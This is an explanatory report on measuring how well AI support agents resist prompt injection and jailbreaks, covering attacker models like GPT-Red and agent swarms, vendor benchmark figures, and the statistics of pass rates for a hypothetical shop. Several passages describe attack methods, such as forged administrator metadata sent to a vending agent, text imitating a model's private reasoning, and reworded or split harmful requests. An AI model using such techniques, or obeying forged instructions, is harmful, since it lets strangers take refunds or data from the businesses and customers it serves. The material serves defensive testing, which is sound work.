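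In the replays, the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, so an attacker who beats a strong model can probably use the same text on agents built on many others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5, so practising on a weak, free model is unlikely to help much against a strong one.

### An attacker trained alongside its targets

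OpenAI's GPT-Red is a program that writes attacks in place of the crowd. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks improve together. Each round starts with an ordinary task for an agent, such as searching a company's files, and a place where a stranger's text could appear. GPT-Red receives a harmful goal and drafts a text, which it can test on the defending model and revise before submitting. A check rejects any text that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach.

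The submitted text then goes into the defender's task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the harmful action happens, and the defender earns one if it ignores the text and finishes the task. In early runs with a single defender, GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks, so the researchers used many defenders. The full run took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

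OpenAI then ran GPT-Red in its own copy of the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. Feedback from the target probably explains part of that lead. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, did about as well as the human red-teamers when it had to write a single text without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target. The researchers also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

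OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model became much harder to break. It resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, apart from one apparent success that OpenAI attributes to a grading error. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the copied competition, with no safeguards around the model, fewer than 4% succeeded. The improvement was largest against text written to look like the model's own private reasoning, which had been the competitors' most successful strategy. In a test of direct injection, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

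OpenAI produced all of these figures, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because the company keeps GPT-Red in-house. A good score against GPT-Red also partly reflects familiarity, since GPT-5.6 learned from the same attacker. To check for this, OpenAI held back some attacks, some datasets and all coding work. GPT-5.6 succeeded on between just over 50% and 89% of those tests, although grading errors caused some of the failures. GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that unfold over several messages, and the shop's customers can send as many messages as they like.

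### A swarm of attackers

By autumn 2026, attacks written by people had almost stopped working on the best models. Replayed attacks from the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Google DeepMind, November 2026), which cites Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. The paper examines whether the problem was solved or the attackers had become too weak to expose the remaining vulnerabilities.

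The attacker consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams, and each team starts with a different strategy. Each agent can try up to 20 texts on the target, or up to 320 per scenario across all agents. The agents share notes, can look up the best texts so far, and learn how close each text came to succeeding. A text that gets the target to call the right tool with the wrong details earns partial credit, so the next agent has something to improve.

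The researchers tested seven models in 100 scenarios, with Gemini 4 Argon running the attack. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
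| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Argon failed in 34 scenarios, 21 of them only after the 150th query, so a tester who stopped at 150 would have missed most of the failures. A tester with a weaker attacker model could have missed all of them, since in the main comparison three smaller Gemini models each ran the same attack on Argon for 150 queries and never succeeded.

The attackers also improved when they could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attack in 35% of scenarios when the attack started with no stored strategies and never added any. When the attack could save each success as a new strategy, the model resisted in 5%. Somebody who spends weeks attacking one shop's agent could learn the same way.

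Google's defences outside the model were switched off in these tests, so the results apply only to the models. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless. In one scenario, the agent books a tutoring session and the planted text gets it to record somebody's blood pressure. The researchers chose such goals because a model may refuse to leak a password just because it recognises leaks as harmful, without detecting that the instruction came from an attacker.

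That choice makes the results more relevant to the shop than they first appear. Its agent issues refunds and sends confirmation emails all day, so nothing about the action itself would signal an attack. The partial scores are less realistic, because an attacker who posts a review would rarely learn that the agent had called the right tool with the wrong order number.

The study includes one small test with Google's outside defences switched on. The target was Gemini 3.6 Flash, the attacking agents ran on GLM-5.3, and the scenarios came from AgentDojo. The attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. This is far below the failure rate in the main test, but the scenarios, budget and attacking model also differed, so the gap doesn't measure what the defences contributed.

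### What the developers report

Developers publish a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what they found. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the prompt-injection comparison from Claude Opus 5's card. The comparison uses a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection, which contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

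Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6.

The last figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the same model family. The table compares the results for GPT-5.6.

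| Test | Reported by | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks from the 2025 competition | OpenAI | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | OpenAI | 0.05% (Sol) |
| GPT-Red in a copy of the competition | OpenAI | Below 4% of attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | Anthropic | 20.0% (Sol) |

All four results could be accurate, because the attacks, scenarios and settings differed, and fifteen attempts give an attacker more chances than one. But a shop that uses GPT-5.6 could truthfully advertise either "no successful attacks" or "one in five". Each company also published the figures favorable to its own model.

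Newer results come from Gray Swan's new public tracker of model safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. This was the best result, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls what it publishes.

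Argon, the model with the 2.3% result, also failed in 34 of 100 scenarios against the swarm. Both numbers are correct, but the first is for somebody trying 15 attacks from a collection, and the second is for a capable attacker working on a single scenario for 320 queries.

Even within one benchmark, the success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for especially strong attacks on that model: 4.7% succeeded with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, at least one of the 100 would almost always succeed, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. In the competition, which included many weak attempts, the same model's rate was 0.5%.

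An attack's chance of success also depends on what the agent operates. VentureBeat reports that the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate results for each type of task. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

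Anthropic also publishes some results with its safeguards on and off.

| Model and setting | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 0 of 129 scenarios |

Each row measures success differently, so rates should be compared only within a row. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from a test in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic's earlier browser safeguards had reduced that model's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, so adding safeguards doesn't guarantee much improvement. The Decoder reported the zero for Opus 5 under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although the article limits Anthropic's claim to the company's own software. The Space Lab describes the safeguards as probes that look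 for injections in what the model reads, plus a separate classifier that reviews risky actions before they run.

A shop that rents Opus 5 and connects it to its own refund tool gets the model in the middle column, and has to build or buy the equivalent of the right-hand column. Google likewise surrounds Gemini with detectors and system-level safeguards, and a shop using Gemini would have to check which of them come with the service it pays for.

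### Jailbreak results

The nonprofit FAR.AI tested how well four leading models withstand jailbreaks in the most dangerous subjects, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes 1,500 attacks on each model, assembled from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Software combined techniques at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and experts guided the other 500. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

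The testers found 448 working attacks on Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, after spending enough to put the cost of a working attack above $14,200. FAR.AI calls its standard a floor because it uses only public techniques, and an attacker who invents a new one might do better.

GPT-5.6 Sol has a perfect score on this jailbreak test but a poor one in Anthropic's injection comparison. The gap is understandable, because a dangerous subject is easier to recognise than a harmless-looking request from the wrong person. A shop that picks a model by its jailbreak score may therefore be choosing protection against something its customers seldom attempt.

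The networking company Cisco, which also sells AI security products, tested what happens when an attacker keeps trying after a refusal. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the tests used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 prompts spread over 1,456 longer conversations, across 15 commercial models. The attackers adopted personas, reworded refused requests or split them into innocent-looking parts. Despite the headline, most of these attacks are jailbreaking as this report uses the term, because the user is trying to get content the model should refuse.

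| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro and two other Amazon models did better in the longer conversations, which suggests that the two sets of attacks differed in more than length. The gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. Each model also had only about 97 conversations, too few to read much into a difference of a few points. But the order of the models changed a great deal between the two tests, and a support chat usually has several turns, so the shop should give more weight to the second column.

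### Tests that resemble a shop

Vendy, the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, is the closest match to the shop's agent in this research. It talks to customers in Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals against Vendy.

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red had a description of the system and could see the agent's tool calls in the simulation. After trying many messages there, it sent the real agent a message with invented metadata that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. This is direct injection through an ordinary customer channel. The shop's engineers had the same trick in mind when they wrote their cases about forged notices from management. OpenAI says it disclosed the weaknesses and that new safeguards are being tested.

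One agent and three goals are too few to estimate a success rate. OpenAI also doesn't state which model Vendy ran on, so nobody can compare the result with that model's benchmark score. The case does show that an attack that works on a simulation can also work on the live system. The shop could block this particular attack with ordinary code that checks the sender's account before accepting any message as an administrator's instruction, regardless of how the message looks.

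OpenAI's tests of direct injection are the next most relevant. The operator's message sets a rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and an attacker writes the customer's message. In one test, the attacker pretended to respect the rule and asked for a search pattern that would confirm the PIN had not leaked, but a correct pattern has to contain the PIN.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which is good news for a shop with a staff discount code to protect. The result is less informative about whether the agent would enforce the returns policy when a customer pleads or lies. A test of that needs a written policy, an order database and simulated customers who want something the policy forbids, and it has to check what the agent paid out. None of the percentages in this section comes from such a test, so the shop can't use them to estimate how often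 its most common kind of attack would succeed.

### From the model's score to the shop's agent

Suppose the engineers rent Claude Opus 5 and take its 0.2% at face value. On an ordinary day, 10 of the shop's 10,000 conversations are hostile. At 0.2%, attackers would get one wrongful refund every 50 days, compared with the two a day the shop assumed when it set its budget.

The figure covers text that a stranger planted in a tool result or a web page. It doesn't apply to the ten hostile customers, who type into the chat, some without using injection at all. The true rate for them might be lower if most are amateurs, or far higher if the agent gives in to pleading.

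For planted reviews, the 0.2% figure at least measures the right kind of attack, but many conversations can expose the agent to the same review. If an agent reads a popular kettle's reviews in 500 conversations a day and one review is hostile, a 0.2% success rate means one successful attack a day. But that rate is an average over many different texts, most of which would never work. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, at least half succeeded again. A review that works half the time would succeed 250 times a day.

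Attacks are also harder in real conditions than in the tests. In the competition, the hostile text always reached the agent, at a point in the conversation that the attacker could see. The shop's agent may never fetch the review, the review form may cut the text short, and each customer asks something different. If the shop keeps reviews out of refund conversations, as suggested earlier, a review can't cause a refund, whatever the model's score.

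The shop's instructions can also raise or lower the rate. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its chat service's system message made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did when rented without a system message.

According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, Anthropic recommends that developers who use the model through its paid service add comparable safeguards themselves. A shop's system message may instead weaken the agent's safeguards. If it tells the agent to keep every customer happy and avoid saying no, it encourages the agent to give in to a persistent customer.

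A model's resistance to attack also depends on its settings and version. Cisco found that switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of longer attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), none of the public benchmarks or model cards the researchers reviewed reported this difference. A shop that turns reasoning off to get faster replies may be running a much weaker model than the one whose score it read. The same applies if it rents a cheaper version, since the smaller variants of GPT-5.6 resist injection less well than Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released with two levels of safeguards.

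Limits in the refund tool don't change the model's benchmark score, because a successful attack still counts as one. But they reduce the shop's loss from that attack to an amount it could absorb.

A bad score is more informative than a good one. If attackers compromise a model 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, the shop should assume that a stranger with a collection of known attack texts can control it, and should rent that model only if code restricts everything the agent can do. A score of 2% shows only that one set of attacks mostly failed against one configuration. That is a good reason to shortlist the model, but the shop still has to attack its own agent.

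The shop can measure the effect of its own additions by running the same attacks on the bare model, with simple copies of the tools, and on the finished agent. If the finished agent does worse, something in the instructions or the tools is making the attacks more effective. Dziemian and colleagues have published their testing software, though not most of the attack texts, so the shop could use the software with its own scenarios in place of theirs.

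The swarm results also suggest a change to the test plan in the previous section. Three attacking models with 15 rounds each would try only 45 texts for each combination of harm and route, repeating each text in 20 situations. Against Gemini 4 Argon, most successes came after 150 queries. The shop could instead try 320 texts once each and repeat only the promising ones. For all 12 combinations, the first pass would take 3,840 conversations, about a third of the 10,800 in the original plan. A single try might miss a text that works only occasionally, but 45 texts are too few to learn much about a strong model.

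## What a single-run pass rate leaves out

The shop's own evidence is still one run of 200 hand-written cases with no failures. Even if those cases were a fair sample of the conversations the agent will have, which is a generous assumption, an agent that fails far more often than the shop can accept could have passed all 200.

### What 200 clean cases rule out

If the agent fails in a share p of conversations, it passes all 200 independent cases with probability (1 − p)^200. An agent that issued wrongful refunds in 0.5% of conversations would make ten times as many as the shop's budget allows, but it would still have a 37% chance of a perfect score. At a failure rate of 1% the chance is 13%, and at 1.5% it is about 5%.

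Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. For n clean trials, it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 200 trials the bound is 1.49%. The bound is approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 200 trials, this gives 1.5%. At 10,000 conversations a day, a failure rate at that bound would mean 150 failures a day, against a budget of five wrongful refunds.

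The more familiar plus-or-minus margin doesn't work when a sample has no failures, because it estimates uncertainty from the failures and so comes out as zero. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, resampling the data for attacks that never succeeded gave an interval from 0% to 0%, whereas the exact upper bound was 3.6%.

The bound is a pessimistic limit on the failure rate, and a forecast for the next action is lower. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when to let an agent act without human approval, calculates both after ten clean approvals. The upper bound is 25.9%, while the chance of a failure on the eleventh action is 1 in 12 if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The same reasoning gives the shop a 1 in 202 chance of a failure in its next conversation, or about 0.5%, which is also ten times the refund budget.

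The shop needs more trials to support a lower failure rate, and more still if any of them fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that 45 trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. One failure raises the number to 77, and two raise it to 105. The table gives rounded numbers for 95% confidence and failure rates closer to what a shop would want.

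| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The shop's limit for wrongful refunds was one in 2,000 conversations. Showing that the agent meets it takes about 6,000 trials without a failure, which would cost about $500 at the email challenge's rate of eight cents per attempt. The limit for leaks was one in 500,000, which takes 1.5 million trials without a failure. That would cost $125,000 and equal the number of conversations the shop has in 150 days. Nobody is likely to run that test for a support agent, so for leaks the shop has to rely on code that restricts where the agent can send data.

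The 1.5% bound also depends on the shop reporting every run. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of passing all 200 cases in a single run, but a 51% chance of doing so at least once in five runs. The bound no longer holds if the engineers rerun the suite until it passes and report only the last run.

### Attempts add up

The same arithmetic applies to a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. This is why about 300 clean trials rule out a 1% rate in the first row of the table: at that rate, 300 attempts would have had a 95% chance of exposing a failure. Similarly, the shop's 200 clean cases rule out only failure rates at which at least one of 200 attempts would nearly always succeed. The test doesn't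 cover an attacker who makes more than 200 attempts.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single try can miss. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, an old, small open model. The model complied with none of them when each was sent once. When they sent each request 100 times with the same wording and settings, an evaluating model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

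If all 50 requests were equally risky, an attack success rate of 0.7% per try would explain the result, and a single run of all 50 would show no failures about 70% of the time. The true rate may be lower, because some answers were incoherent and picking the worst of 100 gives the evaluator 100 chances to make a mistake. The model is also far weaker than any model the shop would rent. But the attacker needed no skill and only had to resend the same requests.

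### Two suites with the same average

An average failure rate doesn't show whether sending the same message again can change the result. Suppose two suites of 100 cases each have an average failure rate of 1%. In suite A, every case fails 1% of the time, as it might if the agent occasionally miscounted the days since delivery. In suite B, 99 cases never fail and one always does, perhaps because the agent pays out whenever a customer attaches something that looks like a return form from the warehouse.

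Suite B produces exactly one failure in every run. Suite A produces no failures in 37% of runs, exactly one in another 37%, and two or more in the rest. An engineer who runs a suite once and sees a single failure therefore can't tell which suite it is. Rerunning only the failed case ten times would take little compute and would distinguish them, since the case would fail all ten times in suite B and probably never in suite A.

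Retries affect the two suites very differently. The table shows the share of cases that an attacker breaks at least once.

| Attempts per case | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

In suite A, an attacker can pick any case and repeat it until it works. In suite B, repeated attempts fail on 99 of the cases, but whoever finds the last one has an attack that works every time and can be shared. Engineers can repair the fault in suite B, ideally with a check in the refund tool. Suite A has no particular fault to repair, so the shop has to limit the damage each failure can do.

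Real models behave like a mixture of the two. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, some harmful requests succeeded on nearly every try, a long tail succeeded rarely, and many never succeeded in 100 tries. Putting the average rate for such a suite into the formula overstates what retries achieve, because many retries are spent on cases that will never break.

### Passing every time

Testers can measure consistency directly by running each case several times. *τ-bench* (2024) tests customer-service agents in retail and airline settings. A language model plays a customer with a short brief, such as to change an order, and the agent has tools, a database and a written policy it must follow. The benchmark resembles the shop far more than any of the attack benchmarks do, although its customers don't try to attack the agent.

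The benchmark introduced pass^k, the probability that the agent passes a case in all of k repeated runs, averaged over cases. An older measure from code generation, pass@k, is the probability of passing in at least one of k runs. Pass@k makes sense for code because a programmer can test five drafts and keep the one that works. A customer gets one conversation, and the next customer with the same problem should get the right answer too.

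To estimate either measure, testers run each case n times and count the passes, c. They then consider every possible group of k runs out of the n. The share of groups made up entirely of passes estimates pass^k, and the share with at least one pass estimates pass@k. In symbols, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a,

pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

pass@k = 1 − average of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

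If the agent passes a case in 9 of 10 runs, 126 of the 252 ways to choose five runs exclude the failed one. The case therefore contributes 50% to pass^5 and 100% to pass@5. Suite A has a pass^100 of 37%, and suite B has 99%.

An agent passes an attack case by resisting the attack, so 1 − pass^k is the chance that an attacker who repeats the same attack k times succeeds at least once. Pass@k is worthless here, because an agent that resisted only one of a hundred attempts would still pass at k = 100.

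*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of *τ-bench*, reports that the original still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single right answer, and that its way of combining scores overstates how well some models perform. An unsolvable task fails on every run, so it looks the same as the bad case in suite B. The shop should read a few of the conversations before concluding that the agent, and not the test, is at fault.

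### More runs or more cases

Suites A and B show the two sources of error in a pass rate. Cases differ from one another, and runs of the same case differ too. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the variance of an average score over n cases with T runs each as

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where σ_b² is the variance between cases and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same case. In suite A, σ_b² is zero and σ_w² is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0099. In suite B the numbers are the other way round. The total is 0.0099 in both, and with one run per case only the total affects the result.

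If each suite is a random sample from a larger population of cases, the standard error of the failure rate after one run is about one percentage point for both. Ten runs reduce it to 0.3 points for suite A but leave it unchanged for suite B, because every run of B gives the same results. The shop would need new cases to learn whether cases like the bad one make up one in 50 of the population or one in 500.

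The shop's clean result has the same weakness. If the agent always fails in 1% of customers' situations, a random list of 200 cases has a 13% chance of including none of them. Running the same list ten times doesn't change that chance. The 2,000 clean results would support a failure rate below 0.15%, but only as an average over those 200 cases.

If the total number of conversations, nT, is fixed, the second term of the formula stays the same, while the first shrinks as the number of cases, n, grows. New cases are therefore at least as good as extra runs for estimating the average. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, differences between cases account for five times as much variance as differences between runs. At that ratio, with 400 conversations, running 100 cases four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 cases 40 times each.

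Somebody has to write each new case, while another run costs a few cents, so extra runs are often what the shop can afford. Only repeated runs can show which cases are unreliable, or whether a repair has worked. They also help when the engineers compare two versions of the agent on the same cases, because the differences between cases largely cancel out and most of the remaining noise comes from the runs.

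Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases, σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). They ran each question of GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for AI assistants, 64 times. On the hardest level, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.30, so about 70% of the variance came from chance differences between runs. GPT-5's was 0.63. They treat values below 0.5 as a sign of poor reliability but note that cases of similar difficulty can also produce them. This happens in the shop's Suite A, which has a correlation of zero even though the agent passes each case 99% of the time. For a suite that an agent nearly always passes, pass^k is therefore easier to interpret.

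### Why paraphrases don't count

Suppose the engineers wrote 20 attack ideas in ten wordings each to reach 200 cases. If the agent recognises one wording of a forged notice from management, it will probably recognise the other nine, and if it falls for one, it will probably fall for several. Results for the same idea are correlated, so the 200 cases provide much less information than 200 independent ones.

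Survey statisticians make a standard correction for this. With m cases in each group and a correlation of ρ within groups, n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the shop's 200 cases are worth 36, and a clean run supports a failure rate below about 8%. If all ten wordings always succeed or fail together, the 200 cases are worth 20, and the bound is 14%. The shop can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count ideas, not wordings.

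Large totals elsewhere call for the same caution. The competitor who entered 63 nearly identical texts in the Gray Swan competition added 63 attempts to the count but tested little more than one idea. Paraphrases are still useful for checking fixes, but they shouldn't count toward the n in 3/n.

### How much identical runs vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much a score varies between repeated runs of the same setup. They ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, and used automated tests to check each repair. They combined three open models, two agent programs and two temperature settings into 12 configurations, and ran each configuration on the whole set ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

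The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A developer who ran the agent once could have published any score in that range. The agents were also inconsistent on individual tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. Over five runs, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time. If every task had been equally hard, those last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. If the agent had always solved the same tasks, both would have been 34.4%.

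Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input gives the same output. In practice, small rounding differences in the hardware and the way a server groups requests can change which token is most likely. At temperature zero, one configuration still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

A tiny difference early in a run can decide its outcome. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same 93 tokens, then wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one run and "check" it in the other. After writing "search", it looked in a single file and put the repair in the wrong place, while after writing "check", it searched the whole folder and fixed the fault. A support conversation has the same structure, because each reply and lookup influences the next.

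Small improvements are therefore hard to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, a team needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points, and 36 runs for a gain of one point. These figures are for coding agents that solved between roughly a sixth and two thirds of their tasks, a range where scores can vary most. The shop's agent passes nearly every case, so its score will vary by fewer points, but the differences that matter to the shop are also smaller. If each of its 200 cases fails 1% of the time, a run has no failures 13% of the time and four or more 14% of the time. An engineer who saw four failures in one run and none in the next, after editing the agent's instructions, might easily credit the edit for a difference that was due to chance.

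In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They also point out that a team can't hold a hosted model constant. They fixed the model's name and the agent's version, but the provider can change the software behind that name at any time, and so can the provider of the shop's model.

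Refusals also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests at 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same verdict (refused, partly answered or answered) in all 20. At temperature zero, 5% to 12% still got varying verdicts, though some of those changes were errors by the model that labelled the answers.

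The changes were concentrated where the rule was unclear. For one model, 89% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the requests about self-harm. If the shop's agent behaves similarly, it will refuse a crude demand for someone else's refund every time, but its response will be unpredictable when a customer tells a sad story on day 31 or has only partial documentation of a breakage, so these are the cases to run repeatedly.

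### Success rates that measure different things

Even precise success rates can be impossible to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method drew 392 answers for each harmful request, eight at each of 49 settings, and judged success by the answer that scored as most harmful. The second drew one answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap may be weak evidence of which method is better.

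Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how far repetition alone would go. Another study had reported that 31% of its harmful requests worked on Llama 2 7B in one try, without any jailbreak. With 50 tries at a high temperature, Chouldechova and colleagues got 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak methods did worse than repeating the plain request 50 times.

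A further experiment produced a real case of the pattern in the two-suite example. As the researchers raised the temperature, the success rate within 49 tries rose, but the average success rate on one try didn't show this because it stayed near 20% over most of the range. At higher temperatures, some requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which becomes a large chance over 49 tries.

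The number of tries can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared a method that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewriting method led by 32 points when it could use up to 25 answers and the story method got one. When each could use at most five, the rewriting method trailed by 50 points. For the second comparison, they also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting method could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

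Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is meaningful only relative to a stated threat model, which specifies what counts as success, the attacker's possible goals and how often each comes up, and the attacker's resources. The goals need to be chosen carefully. In one set of ten supposedly forbidden political requests, they judged that only one clearly broke the provider's policy. Similarly, a test suite full of requests for napalm recipes would give a precise result that is irrelevant to the shop. The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded also makes errors, and these can differ between systems.

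### An attacker doesn't sample

Every bound so far applies only to future conversations that resemble the tested ones. It is fair to assume this resemblance for miscounted days and unprovoked rudeness if the shop draws its test cases at random from real traffic, but the engineers' 200 cases were not drawn that way. The assumption fails for attackers, who look for the cases the shop left out. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that even a valid bound from a test does not cover an attacker who behaves normally until the test is over.

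Random sampling can also include too few attacks to show how often they succeed. Suppose the shop checks 6,000 of its real conversations and finds no wrongful refunds. It can then claim a wrongful-refund rate below one in 2,000 for traffic of that kind. But if only one conversation in 1,000 is hostile, the sample contains about six attacks. Six failed attacks only rule out a success rate above 39%. An agent that gives in to a third of all attackers could pass this check, then give in to hundreds on a day when a thousand arrived.

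In the email challenge, by contrast, all 6,000 attempts were hostile. The rule of three would again give one in 2,000, but that rate applies to another attempt by someone like the 2,000 participants, many of whom probably tried the same things, and not to a more skilled attacker who didn't take part.

### What a query-budget curve adds

For attacks, the shop can replace the single percentage with a curve. The shop gives an attacker a maximum number of attempts at each goal, records the first attempt that succeeds, and plots the share of goals achieved against the number of attempts. Suite B's curve would stay flat at 1%, while suite A's would climb towards 100%.

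Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain why such curves have different shapes. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests broken is then about

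1 − c × N^(−α),

where c and α depend on how the chances are spread. When many requests are almost unbreakable, α is small and the curve climbs slowly, but it keeps climbing. Curves with different spreads can cross. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method did worse than another on the first try and better by the fifteenth.

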